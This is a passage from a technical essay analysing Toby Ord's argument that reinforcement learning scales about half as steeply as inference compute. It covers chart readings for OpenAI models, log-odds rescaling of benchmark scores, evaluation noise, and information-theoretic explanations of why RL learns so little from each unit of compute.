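The Sonnet comparison covers the first step, from a base model to a reasoning model. Ord considered it even more important to find out what happens when a developer gives an existing reasoning model ten times more RL. The extra RL should move the line of score against tokens up or to the left, and let the model use even longer chains of thought.

The preprint of *How Well Does RL Scale?* includes a rough test of this. Ord measured the horizontal distance between the lines for successive models on charts that OpenAI published at their launches. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. If RL has half the slope of inference, the extra training should improve scores as much as using about 3.2 times as many tokens. On the chart, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, both on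 GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench's software problems.

The first result is decent evidence for the factor of two, because it comes from a different kind of chart and holds thinking length fixed, which the original RL panel may not have done.

The GPT-5 result is much weaker, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. Ord writes that the shift "would fit" another tenfold increase, which in effect infers the increase from the rule the comparison is supposed to test. If OpenAI had only tripled its RL compute, the same shift would mean that a tenfold increase in RL compute helped as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. If OpenAI had multiplied it by 100, RL's slope would be a quarter of inference's.

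OpenAI also changed other things between these models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes GPT-5 as the result of scaling post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, and post-training includes more than RL. If the models underlying GPT-5 and o3 differ in size, a token from each took a different amount of compute, so token counts are not a reliable measure of inference compute. New data and better pre-training could also have moved the lines.

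Ord anticipated this problem and thought it would inflate the RL boost. That is plausible, since OpenAI presumably made other improvements too, and they all count towards the threefold saving. RL alone would then account for less than a factor of three, and the true ratio of slopes would be more than two.

Developers can also aim directly at shorter reasoning. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. It also reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. By Ord's exchange rate, an 8.6-fold saving in tokens would take 74 times as much RL. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, however, so the total cost fell only about threefold. The drop in tokens can't all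 be credited to RL, and it doesn't mean that compute fell by as much.

Even if the factor of two is right, it doesn't determine how later gains divide between RL and thinking. OpenAI described o3 as having ten times more of both than o1. With slopes of 15 and 30, a third of the gain would come from RL and the rest from thinking. RL's share in the Sonnet comparison was smaller than that on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond. In the LessWrong comments, Ord considered a developer who increases inference 100-fold for every tenfold increase in RL. RL would then contribute only 20% of the gain, because it gets half as many tenfold increases and each is half as effective.

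### Where extra thinking stops helping

All of these comparisons cover only scores that both models can reach. They don't measure whether RL raises the score at which extra thinking stops helping, which the LessWrong commenter who asked Ord about Grok 4 considered the main reason for doing RL. A developer has little need to train a model to do something an existing model can already do by thinking longer. The commenter argued that GPT-5 with a lot of inference is much better than GPT-4 with a lot of inference, so their curves must level off at different heights.

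If so, how much of the gain is attributed to RL and how much to inference depends heavily on which is added first. The invented model from the start of this account scores 40% with 1,000 tokens before RL, 50% with 1,000 tokens after RL, and 80% with 20,000 tokens after RL. If it would have scored 42% with 20,000 tokens before RL, then adding RL first attributes 30 of the 40 points to longer thinking, as before, while adding longer thinking first attributes only 2 points to it and the other 38 to RL. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because most of the gain requires both RL and longer thinking, and that shared gain is counted toward whichever is added second.

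The exchange rate, meaning how much more thinking would replace a given amount of RL, has the same problem. We can estimate it only for scores below 42%, because the untrained model never scores higher.

A forecaster who models when AI will be able to automate programming made this objection using real data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. On METR's chart of performance against tokens, GPT-4o levels off at tasks of around 10 minutes, while GPT-5 gets beyond two hours when it uses the most tokens. GPT-5 looks slightly more expensive than GPT-4o for 10-minute tasks, but the forecaster called it essentially an infinite improvement in cost for two-hour tasks, or even tasks a little over 20 minutes.

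The forecaster then applied Ord's exchange rates. In the forecaster's model, the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was equivalent to about 10,000 times more training compute. By Ord's figures, 100 times more inference could replace that increase if it all came from RL, or a million times more if it all came from pre-training. But GPT-4o's curve is nearly flat, so neither multiple would bring it close to two hours. The forecaster admits this reasoning is a little too simple, since a model has some chance of success at every task length, but thinks the conclusion still holds.

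This comparison is a strong argument against treating 100 times more thinking as a general substitute for RL. It is weaker evidence about RL in particular, because OpenAI improved much else between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the chart can't show which changes raised the performance ceiling.

Experiments on matched pairs of models come closer to a direct test. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after RL, giving them up to 16 attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The main case was Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. Of 24 ordinary ways of sampling answers, none let the base model match the RL model when each model had one, two or four attempts. Two did with eight attempts, and 13 did with 16. With more elaborate search methods added, the base model could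 match the RL model's score at every number of attempts.

So inference can sometimes substitute for RL, and Sun and colleagues suggest that RL mostly made good answers easier to find. But counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct assumes that somebody can tell which attempt that is, which is often the hard part in practice. Sun and colleagues also set AIME apart as "floor-bound", so their evidence is weakest on the kind of hard mathematics where a ceiling would matter most.

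Zhang and colleagues' AIME results look better for RL. They applied power sampling to the model before RL, repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer to favour text to which the model assigns higher probability. This uses a lot of extra inference compute but no further training. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, it did no better overall than taking the model's most probable token at each step. Sixteen separate attempts helped more, with the model before RL solving 30% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 19.3% for the RL-trained model on a single attempt. The RL-trained model solved 40% when it also had sixteen attempts.

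Both studies used small models with modest amounts of RL, and neither let a model without RL write a chain 100 times as long. But they suggest that more inference can replace RL fairly well on problems the base model sometimes gets right, and helps much less on harder problems that it hardly ever gets right.

### The tokens still have to be paid for

Ord accepted much of this in a reply on LessWrong, saying that most of the benefit of RL comes from making longer chains of thought useful. But developers still have to run the longer chains to get that benefit, so RL does not let them avoid a tenfold or hundredfold rise in the cost of each use.

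The commenter found this "less spicy" than the original essay and thought most people would already agree with it. Ord conceded that the essay's closing sentence had come across as stronger than intended. In October 2025, Ord wrote that "we may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, then changed this to "may be losing" in the November preprint.

Epoch AI took a similar position in February 2026. It agreed that RL had made possible tasks, including many of METR's, that models could not do before with any amount of inference. It also agreed with Ord that RL had done so largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Harder tasks often have more steps, and RL doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into the computation behind each token. On this view, the chains are long partly because the jobs are bigger, and whether they are expensive depends on what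 a person would charge for the same work.

The need for longer thinking may also be temporary. In a February 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay, a reader called Peter pointed out that developers can filter a model's long answers and train the next model on the good ones. The next model may then need less thinking for the same problem, because training has built the benefit of the earlier inference into its weights. Peter also argued that comparisons of public models can't show how much RL contributed, because the base model, the rest of post-training and the test settings all change together. Measuring RL's contribution would take tests at fixed token budgets over several generations, with the developer changing one ingredient at a time.

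How much further RL can extend useful thinking remains in dispute. The LessWrong commenter expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last three, because they would make even longer chains worthwhile. Ord doubted that most users would pay for chains that long. He never proposed that developers give up on RL, though, and suggested in his discussion thread with Tremlett that they might divide their compute between pre-training, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2.

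In a later forum comment, Ord guessed that the inference line would also become slightly less steep once a model's chain of thought outgrows its context window, which is about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Past that limit, the model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. The usual scaling curves stop before this point, so they don't show how much the slope would drop.

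## How accuracy scores bend the slopes

Ord measures his slopes in percentage points of accuracy, which can only range from 0% to 100%. A model that improves at a steady rate gains fewer and fewer points as it nears 100%. If OpenAI had measured RL scaling mostly near the top of that range and inference scaling mostly in the middle, RL could have looked half as effective for that reason alone.

### Why the curve has to bend

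Scores follow an S-curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis because a model with very little compute fails nearly every problem, and one with enough compute may solve nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) build a statistical model on this idea in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a score rises in line with a model's capability unless the test is far too easy or far too hard, and they use an S-curve to make the change between the flat and rising parts gradual.

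Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive a similar shape from pre-training. A model's error in predicting the next token falls as a power of training compute, *C*. If an answer takes *T* tokens and one wrong token spoils it, then

accuracy = exp(−*A* × *T* × *C*^(−α)),

where *A* and α are constants. Against log compute this is a lopsided S, steepest at a score of about 37%. The derivation treats tokens as independent and concerns pre-training, so RL curves need not follow it, but it gives a second shape to try on Ord's numbers.

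### The slopes in log-odds

The usual way to straighten an S-curve is to convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. The scale has no top or bottom. Here are the chart readings converted this way:

| Reading | Rise in score | Rise in log-odds | Increase in compute | Log-odds per tenfold increase |
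|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 chart, thinking | 20% to 80% | −1.39 to 1.39 | 100 times | 1.39 |
| o1 chart, RL | 33% to 66% | −0.71 to 0.66 | 100 times | 0.69 |
| o3 launch chart, RL | 26% to 88% | −1.05 to 1.99 | 10,000 times | 0.76 |

The slope for thinking is 2.0 times the slope for RL on the o1 chart and 1.8 times on the o3 chart. Ten times the thinking multiplies the odds of solving a problem by four, while ten times the RL roughly doubles them. The lopsided curve gives ratios of 2.0 and 1.7, so the ceiling does not account for Ord's factor of two. Measuring in raw points slightly favors RL on the o1 chart, because the RL dots all lie in the middle of the scale, where points are easiest to gain.

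Rescaling also makes little difference for a more general reason. An exchange rate compares how much RL compute and how much inference compute it takes to move a model from one score to another. On the o1 chart, going from 33% to 66% took 100 times as much RL compute, or 10 to 13 times as much inference compute, depending on how one interpolates. A new vertical scale relabels the scores in the same way for both kinds of compute, so it leaves these multiples unchanged.

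The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. This is a serious objection to many claims about the pace of AI progress. It matters much less for an exchange rate between RL and inference compute, which needs only the ranking, provided that both lines cover the same scores on the same test.

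The log-odds calculation has a weak point, which is its assumption that the ceiling is 100%. If both curves levelled off at 90%, the o1 ratio would be 2.1, but the ratio with the o3 chart would drop to 1.4, because a score of 88% would be close to the ceiling. AIME itself doesn't impose such a limit, since the best models now score so near 100% that Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its AIME benchmark. A particular training recipe might still have a lower ceiling, which researchers can estimate only by fitting it to data from a controlled run.

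### Where the ceiling does matter

Suppose ten times the thinking always quadruples the odds of a correct answer and ten times the RL always doubles them. The true ratio is then exactly two at every score, but the gains in percentage points vary widely.

| Starting score | Gain from 10 times the thinking | Gain from 10 times the RL | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.4 points | 4.5 points | 2.7 |
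| 20% | 30.0 points | 13.3 points | 2.3 |
| 50% | 30.0 points | 16.7 points | 1.8 |
| 80% | 14.1 points | 8.9 points | 1.6 |
| 95% | 3.7 points | 2.4 points | 1.5 |

Comparing different rows can be misleading. For example, measuring thinking from 20% and RL from 95% would give a ratio of more than 12.

The floor has the same effect as the ceiling, and it inflated Ord's figure for longer thinking on OTIS Mock AIME. Ord credited longer thinking with 92% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain, or 45 points against 4 for the RL boost. But the base model scored close to zero, where an S-curve flattens out and lies above the straight line that Ord extended downwards. The straight line therefore makes the RL boost look too small. Each point is also a larger change in log-odds near the floor. If the base model scored 5%, for instance, the 4 and 45 points become 0.6 and 2.5 in log-odds, and the share from thinking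 drops to 80%. If it scored 2%, the share is 71%.

Scaling inference still has a large advantage over scaling reinforcement learning, as it did with every S-curve Ord tried. But the 4 points are a weak basis for a percentage. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* page describes a set of 45 problems, so 4 points is less than two problems.

### Two tests, one model

How steeply a score climbs depends on the test as much as on the model. A model might take two tests of ten problems each, solving each problem once its compute reaches that problem's threshold. The first test has similar problems, with thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 units of compute. The second test's thresholds range from 1 to 100,000 units.

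| Compute | Score on the narrow test | Score on the broad test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

Both columns show the same model and the same compute. On the narrow test, the score rises 50 points per tenfold increase in compute over part of the range and stays flat elsewhere, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 looks wasted. On the broad test, every tenfold step adds 20 points.

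Real tests differ in the same way. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the puzzles of ARC-AGI and the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML are equally difficult, because a model at about 145 should score 50% on either. But to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to improve by about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

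As the post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, a broad test has fewer problems at each level of difficulty than a narrower test of the same size, so it measures any one level less precisely. It can also miss some levels entirely. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every problem in 25 popular benchmarks and found that ten gave heavy weight to some levels at the expense of others. They also proved that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring problems, the benchmark may not register the improvement at all, however many times one repeats the test.

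*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Reasoning models of different sizes added up lists of numbers, and their chance of a right answer decayed roughly exponentially with the length of the list. The decay scale was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If success starts at 100% and decays to zero, the largest model leads the smallest by 7 percentage points on lists of two numbers, 74 points on lists of 100 and 25 points on lists of 500. The measured benefit of a larger model therefore depends heavily on the list length chosen for the test.

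The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 show the same thing with current models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Terminal-Bench Science is a set of scientific tasks for AI agents, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
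| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 1.8 |

Whatever OpenAI spent on Astra barely improved its GPQA Diamond score but greatly improved its Terminal-Bench Science score. In log-odds, the gain on FrontierMath is slightly larger than the gain on Terminal-Bench Science, although it is only a third as large in percentage points. But when a score is close to 100%, a single problem can change the log-odds a lot. A score of 97.6% on a few dozen problems probably means one failure, and a second failure would have reduced the log-odds gain from 2.1 to about 1.4.

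These effects don't change the ratio of the slopes on the o1 chart much, because both panels use AIME, and a narrow spread of difficulty steepens both lines alike. The ratio would depend on the mix of problems only if RL and longer thinking helped with different ones, for example if RL taught the model new techniques while longer thinking mostly caught arithmetic slips. Comparing slopes from different test sets can distort the ratio, because the sets may differ in their spread of difficulty. Ord's use of the o3 chart is a mild case of this problem.

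### How noisy is a 15-problem exam?

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points on a 15-problem exam and 9 on a 30-problem exam.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and reported that scores varied by 5 to 15 points on small tests such as the 2024 AIME. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging more runs greatly reduces the variation. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), where each score averaged 32 attempts per problem, the standard deviation on AIME was only 0.7 to 1.2 points.

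With one attempt at each of 15 problems, the slope between two dots a factor of 100 apart in compute could have a standard deviation of 9 points per tenfold increase, more than half of the 16.5 points that Ord read for RL. With 32 attempts at each problem, the standard deviation would be less than 2 points. The o1 chart does not show how many attempts went into each dot, but accuracy rises too steadily for single runs, so OpenAI probably averaged several.

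Averaging over more attempts makes a model's score on each exam more precise, but it doesn't remove differences between exams. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes repeated tests of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged about 45% on the 2024 AIME problems, 37% on the 2025 problems and 35% on the 2026 problems. The later exams may have been harder for the model, or it may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

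A large difference in accuracy between two sets of problems may be due to chance. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that it did not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this gap was not statistically significant.

An error bar from repeatedly testing one checkpoint also doesn't show whether a second training run would get the same result, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes. OpenAI's RL curves appear to come from one or two runs, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the slope would vary between runs.

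### One attempt, the majority or the best

The score also depends on how several attempts are counted. Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, whereas majority voting and best-of-*k* (which uses some scoring method to choose) reduce the attempts to a single answer.

Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time. With 16 attempts, it has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. If its wrong answers are scattered, with none above 10%, the right answer will usually win a majority vote. But if the model makes the same mistake 40% of the time, that mistake will usually win, and more attempts make it more likely to win. Best-of-*k* matches pass@*k* only if the scoring method never picks a wrong answer over a right one. o1's 83% by majority vote and 93% by best-of-1,000 therefore measure different things, although both used more inference compute.

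Mixed difficulty also limits the gains from repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, four independent attempts would have solved 96%, so most of its failures must be on tasks that it hardly ever solves. A curve of pass@*k* against the number of attempts therefore usually climbs slowly, and its slope can't be used to estimate the slope for longer thinking. Both panels of the o1 chart use pass@1, so Ord's ratio avoids this problem.

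### Measures without a ceiling

Some measures have no maximum, so they can keep rising after a test is full. METR's time horizon is the best known. If *t* is the time that a task takes a skilled person, METR fits the model's chance of success with an S-curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

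Fogelson and colleagues show how closely a model's horizon, the longest task it completes half the time, is related to ordinary accuracy. If a task consists of many steps and the model fails each one with probability ε, the horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% raises the model's success on a ten-step task by 9 points, from 90% to 99%, but lengthens its horizon tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. An engineer who checks an AI's work every hour cares mainly about success on short tasks, while one who wants to hand over a month-long project cares about the horizon.

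Extra inference also looks less effective when performance is measured in time horizons. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that time horizons grow as a power of training compute, but that returns from extra inference diminish sharply. The change of units can't be the cause, for the reason given above. The tasks are different, and many are too long for a weaker model to finish however many tokens it uses, as with GPT-4o on METR's chart.

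The ECI instead fits a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that log-odds on any benchmark rise in a straight line with capability. Its main assumption is that one number can describe a model. This is often nearly true, and Ho and colleagues found that capability scores from an early version of the method predicted time horizons fairly well. But a single number hides specialisation. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest ECI and leads on mathematics, but not on software engineering. An RL run that mostly improved mathematics would have a different slope on the ECI than on AIME.

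A measure with no theoretical ceiling can still run out of hard problems. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) puts the upper end of its confidence interval at 60 hours. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), excluding publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon to about 7 hours, and other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

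## Why reinforcement learning might learn less from each unit of compute

The gap between the two slopes remains when the scale changes, so its cause may lie in how reinforcement learning (RL) works. Ord had suggested a possible cause a month before the essay on the charts. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argued that RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pre-training does for the same compute.

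### One bit per answer

In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and singling out one of them takes roughly 16 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds), so that is the most a model can learn from one token. A model that already knows how common each token is can learn about 11 bits. Once pre-training is well under way, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits.

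In RL, the model learns only whether its whole answer was right, which is at most one bit. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for long reasoning, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks provide even less information per token. METR let o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens on each task in one of its suites. Ord guesses that about a million output tokens would be typical at the limit of o3's ability, which would give at most a millionth of a bit per token.

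Ord gives the overall loss as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, but this range is loose. If pre-training provides 3 bits per token, the loss is a factor of 30,000 for answers of 10,000 tokens and 3 million for answers of a million tokens. A factor of only 1,000 would require answers of about 330 tokens.

The calculation assumes that the checker only reports success or failure, and that the model succeeds about half the time. If the model has probability *p* of solving a problem, one attempt provides on average

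−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Success rates of 10% and 1% also give 0.47 and 0.08 bits, because a near-certain failure is as uninformative as a near-certain success. Ord also assumes that each token takes the same compute in RL as in pre-training. In practice, RL is at a further disadvantage because generating an answer token by token uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text.

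These are all upper limits, as Ord acknowledges. A model may learn much less than the maximum from either kind of training, and some of what it learns in pre-training is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### How far a few bits can go

Experiments with LoRA provide good evidence that RL puts very little information into a model. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights. If RL provides little information, the smaller set should have room for all of it.

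Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this on mathematics problems. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it could provide at most 320,000 bits. Training only the 3 million weights added by the smallest LoRA worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. In supervised learning, where the model imitates example answers token by token, small LoRAs fell behind once the data exceeded what their added weights could store. According to the same article, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, made 5.3 million attempts during training. At one bit each, it could have learned at most two thirds of a megabyte from its rewards.

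Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Doing this with RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 76% to 91%. Supervised learning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

They argue that a reward separates what matters in an answer from what doesn't. Across many attempts, helpful features correlate with success, while irrelevant ones average out. An example answer doesn't show which of its features matter, so a supervised model has to learn the wording along with the method.

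GSM8K is an easy test, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. On the harder AIME problems, training 196 parameters raised the score of a mathematics version of the same model from 13% to 20%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 40%. Still, benchmark scores don't rise by a fixed amount for each bit of training information. If they did, a run with less than a megabyte of feedback could hardly have affected a model that had been trained on trillions of tokens.

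*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to Ord among others, makes the same point in terms of signal and noise. RL produces far fewer bits than pre-training, but all of them concern the task, while most of the bits from pre-training do not. The post points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than RL, although imitation gets a signal from every token. The data are much the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the objective. The post also reports that RL often makes strong gains in as few as ten steps.

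How much a model learns from RL depends heavily on its starting point, though. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) used 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failures in AI training runs. Fifteen steps of RL moved the base model's score on the hard problems only from 0.311 to 0.314, while imitating 1,200 example solutions raised it to 0.785. RL applied after that added only a little. Most of the remaining errors were systematic, meaning the model made the same mistake on every attempt. The RL method learns by comparing different attempts at one problem, so it learns nothing when they all fail in the same way.

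The blog post also acknowledges this limit. RL can make a small, precise change to a model that is already close to solving a task, but could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage of "mid-training" on examples that resemble the task, so that the model produces enough successes for RL to reinforce.

Ord reconciled the argument with RL's success by distinguishing depth from breadth. RL might greatly improve performance on the tasks developers train for while doing little for anything else, much as DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at one game and learned nothing useful about the next. This is plausible, but it fits badly with Ord's use of the argument a month later to explain the o1 and o3 charts. Those charts show mathematics scores, and mathematics is exactly what RL trains for. If scarce information mainly limits breadth, it shouldn't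 make the slope on the AIME shallow.

### A constant handicap does not flatten the line

In October, Ord wrote that the poor scaling of RL "fits with" its information inefficiency. On LessWrong, Jacob replied that this contained a subtle mathematical error. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount, at every stage of training. If pre-training follows the line

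score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

then RL follows

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute/10,000) = (*a* − 4*b*) + *b* × log₁₀(compute).

The line shifts four orders of magnitude to the right and keeps its slope *b*.

RL's slope becomes shallower only if the information it gains per unit of compute keeps falling as training goes on. Suppose that information falls in proportion to compute^(−*s*). The total information then grows as compute^(1−*s*), and if the score rises with the logarithm of the total, the slope falls from *b* to *b*(1 − *s*). Halving the slope requires *s* = ½, so each 100-fold increase in compute would cut the information gained per unit of compute by a factor of ten.

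This is a good objection, and Ord accepted most of it. He replied that the sentence drew a qualitative connection between two large effects, and that the theory did not quite have the right form to explain the charts. He still kept the sentence in the November preprint.

Jacob suggested three ways in which RL could become less informative as training continues. The model may get so good at its training problems that it learns little from solving them. It may overfit, learning things about those problems that don't help on the benchmark. And its answers may get longer, so that each right-or-wrong result takes more compute.

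The first suggestion probably matters little on the o1 chart. If o1's training problems were about as hard for it as the AIME, its success rate on them rose from 33% to 66%, and each attempt provided between 0.91 and 1 bit throughout, by the formula above. This estimate is rough, because a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 50%, yet its attempts provide no information. Developers can also swap in harder problems as the model improves. Overfitting is harder to judge without the training data. Only the third suggestion leads to a definite prediction about the slope.

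### What growing answers do to the slope

Suppose that each training step uses the same number of answers, and that after *n* steps the length of an answer has grown in proportion to *n*^*k*. The compute for one step is then also proportional to *n*^*k*. Adding up all the steps gives

total compute ∝ 1^*k* + 2^*k* + … + *n*^*k* ≈ *n*^(*k*+1)/(*k* + 1).

Taking logarithms, log(compute) equals (*k* + 1) × log *n* plus a constant. Now suppose that the score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in the number of steps, however long the answers are. Then

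score = constant + (*b*/(*k* + 1)) × log₁₀(compute).

So growing answers divide the slope by *k* + 1.

| How answer length grows with steps | *k* | Slope, compared with fixed length | Extra steps from 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | the same | 100 times |
| With the square root | 0.5 | two thirds | 22 times |
| In proportion | 1 | half | 10 times |
| With the square | 2 | one third | 4.6 times |

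In this case, the information argument does imply a change in slope. Each step provides the same number of bits but uses more compute than the one before, so the bits per unit of compute fall as compute^(−*k*/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1, this gives the *s* = ½ needed to halve the slope.

Ord took *k* = 1 from DeepSeek's chart of how R1's answers lengthened during training, and described the growth as about one extra token per "episode". An episode normally means a single answer, but the chart's horizontal axis must show training steps, because Thinking Machines reports that the run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each. This doesn't affect the derivation, which only requires the number of answers per step to be constant.

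R1's answers started at about 500 tokens, and until they had grown well beyond that, their length was closer to fixed than to proportional to the number of training steps. If length rose in a straight line from 500 to 9,000 tokens, going from 80 to 800 steps would take about 17 times the compute, and going from 800 to 8,000 would take about 51 times. Both figures would be 100 if length were strictly proportional to steps. On R1's numbers, then, longer answers divide the slope by about 1.2 over the first stretch and 1.7 over the second. The run was still approaching the limit of two when it ended, and the line on the chart would have bent a little along the way.

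The derivation counts the extra compute that longer answers use but ignores that the extra thinking also raises the score. It also assumes that a training step teaches the model as much from a 9,000-token answer as from a 500-token one, though it may be harder to tell which part of a long answer deserved the credit. Finally, it compares RL with a version whose answers stay the same length, so it yields Ord's ratio only if fixed-length RL would have scaled exactly as steeply as inference. Ord noticed this and called the assumptions "biggish", but still thought the explanation could account for more of the gap than the original argument had.

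Without figures for the length of o1's answers, this remains only a possible explanation of the charts.

### Shorter answers or richer feedback

If growing answers flatten the line, developers could cap their length. Thinking Machines did this in one experiment, limiting answers to 8,192 tokens to save time. The model still had room to backtrack and check its work, but according to the article, the cap limited performance compared with longer chains of thought. A cap may therefore produce a steeper line that levels off sooner. Jacob added that companies have less reason to limit length while good training problems are scarcer than compute, because they want to get as much as possible from each problem.

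They could also get more information out of each answer. Ord mentions giving partial credit, which in principle could deliver as many bits as the score has digits to hold, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. The experiments so far point to useful but modest savings:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a very small model to answer questions with a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches brought the average share of exactly correct answers from 9.2% to 27.1%. The better of two partial-credit rewards brought it to 30.7%. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even though exact matches were what the test counted.
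- *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) uses the outcome of a single answer to decide which of its tokens deserve more weight, and so needs one eighth as many answers per problem. The checker still provides only one bit for each.
- *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) replaced bare scores with written critiques of earlier failures, in a system that learns how to prompt another model. It converged in under half as many steps.

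By Jacob's argument, most such savings would move the line to the left without making it steeper. An eightfold saving at every stage would move it by about 0.9 orders of magnitude. To change the slope, the amount of feedback would have to grow with the length of the answer. If a task twice as long had twice as many separately checked parts, the feedback per token would stay the same and longer answers would no longer flatten the line. Large programming tasks with many independent tests might come close to this, but long proofs that receive a single grade would not.

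### From pre-training to a million times more RL

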